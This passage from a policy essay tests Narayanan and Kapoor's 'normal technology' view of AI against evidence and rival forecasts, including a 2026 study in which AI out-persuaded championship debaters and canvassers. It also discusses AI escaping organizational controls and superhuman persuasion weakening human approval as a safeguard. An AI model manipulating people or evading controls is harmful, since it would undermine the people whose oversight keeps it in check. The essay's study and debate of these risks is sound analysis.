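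The objection is still a good one if the only choice left is between a license and nothing. On Kapoor and Narayanan's scale, a restriction is more extraordinary when a viable, less restrictive alternative exists. So if Congress refused to fund resilience year after year, a supporter of their program could reasonably conclude that this alternative was no longer viable and a narrow license was easier to justify. Kapoor and Narayanan might reply that "viable" means technically possible and that people should keep pressing Congress. A deregulator would have no reason to reconsider licensing, because the deregulatory position never depended on public spending.

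### A forecast about persuasion

The program also rests on predictions, some of which may be wrong. One unusually specific prediction, made by Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025, is that AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The comparison is particularly with teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned that persuasion, like forecasting elections, involves a lot of unavoidable error, and that trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

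Fourteen months later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Each participant exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader without being told which. In three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

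The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who could research the issues beforehand and compete for £1,000 bonuses. AI changed opinions by about six points more than they did. The researchers then let some debaters practice against the AI, review their past performance and see what the AI would have written at key moments. AI still outperformed them by about four points. It also outperformed professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by about six points.

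Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down.

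The fourth experiment measured actual donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or one of 18 canvassers. Compared with people who had discussed something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI about 21 pence more.

| Part of the forecast | What Hackenburg and colleagues tested |
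|---|---|
| Trained humans | Championship debaters and professional canvassers |
| Teams with simple tools | Individuals, who could not paste in prepared text |
| Getting people to act | Only in the donation experiment |
| Against their own self-interest | A voluntary gift of at most £1 |
| A meaningful advantage | Clear at first; about 1.5 points on opinions after several months, and undetectable on donations |

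The forecast still stands as worded, because a small gift to charity is hardly against one's own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this argument in their 2025 essay, where they objected to an evaluation in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily.

Their reasoning has fared much worse. If trained people were already close to the limit, AI shouldn't have beaten championship debaters so consistently. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks, and that AI surpasses people so completely at chess because speed matters there. Speed mattered a great deal in these experiments too. They did say it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limits such as impatience, but a debater's typing speed is a big allowance to make.

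A direct test may never happen, since no ethics board would approve an experiment that tried to persuade people to ruin themselves. Fraud would provide better evidence. If AI scammers took much more money per person contacted than experienced human scammers did, that would count heavily against the forecast.

The normal-technology program could still work if AI became superhumanly persuasive, though it would need some changes. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI would be easier to control if concerns about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. Suppose an AI agent asks an accountant to approve an unusual payment. If it argues better than any colleague could, her approval is a weaker safeguard. A limit on how much money the agent can move would work as well as before, so the program would have to rely more on such limits and less on human judgment.

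Control might also have to move from users to developers. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied. They conclude that accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor usually want control as close to the user as possible, but users can't guard against false claims they don't notice.

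Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This is a reason to worry about concentrated control of AI, which licensing would worsen if it left only a few suppliers. So even if the forecast was wrong, better persuasion doesn't by itself justify licensing.

### If strong AGI arrives soon

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with the *AI 2027* team, states that the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" if companies develop and deploy strong artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a decade. It defines strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply.

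This is a fairly brave commitment, but it leaves Narayanan and Kapoor several ways to defend their framework. They think it might remain useful if strong AGI arrived gradually. High benchmark scores wouldn't refute it either, because they already expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. By the time everyone agreed that strong AGI was in use, it would be late to start writing rules for it.

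An earlier warning sign would be more useful. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over. Whether today's agents meet this test depends on how much setup and checking still counts as "out of the box", and people who already disagree about AI will disagree about that too.

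In February, Narayanan told Sun that the normal-technology view was "not a prediction". But "AI as Normal Technology", his 2025 essay with Kapoor, calls the view a description, a prediction and a prescription. He probably meant only that a good outcome isn't guaranteed. If the view made no prediction, new evidence could never refute it, but he and Kapoor would also lose their main reason for rejecting licensing, which is that they don't expect uncontrollable superintelligence.

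*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project (which also published *AI 2027*), disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it (training it to share human aims). If AI spread faster than expected but people could still control it, governments would need the same safety nets, testing centers and hospital defenses, only sooner. If AI escaped the controls that organizations put on it, those defenses might not be enough, and the case for restricting development would be much stronger.

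Both predictions could fail at once. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. Even then, part of their program would still apply, because *AI 2027*, which expects superintelligence, also favors disclosure, audits and more technical expertise in government. They would probably have to drop their opposition to licensing, as they more or less concede.

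Thompson was right to ask what follows if the normal-technology essay is wrong. If it is, a supporter who took its argument seriously would have to reverse their position on licensing.

### Accelerationists' forecasts

Accelerationists also depend on forecasts, and some of theirs are harder to test. Andreessen's argument about lives lost to delay assumes that faster AI development will save more people than it kills. The e/acc founders' argument from physics doesn't seem to depend on any particular outcome, because they could still say that the universe favors intelligence even if AI caused a disaster.

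The race argument's predictions are clearer, and the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines them over three time horizons. It describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the claim that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The article accepts the race for the sake of argument and examines whether deregulation delivers the national security its supporters promise. That depends on whether an AI lead lasts, whether regulation slows innovation, and whether a country with fewer rules is safer. The article concludes that deregulation does not deliver the promised security, partly because AI spreads quickly.

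Kapoor and Narayanan would agree that a lead in AI doesn't last, since they think hostile states can match the best models within months. But their 2025 essay can't fully answer the race argument because it expressly excludes military AI, where even a short lead could matter.

Accelerationists who want to win an AI race would have little reason left to hurry if they learned that no lead lasts, but those who oppose regulation on principle could keep their position. Thierer could still come to support restrictions if an AI were dangerous enough, because he makes an exception for serious harm.

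News that strong AGI was a year away would separate the camps more sharply. Followers of e/acc would welcome it, and race accelerationists would probably want to reach AGI before China. Sacks would have the most difficulty. In 2025 he reassured people partly by saying that AI models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. If that changed, he would lose one reason for staying calm but gain a new reason to go faster because of the race. Narayanan and Kapoor would have a reason to consider the restrictions they now oppose.
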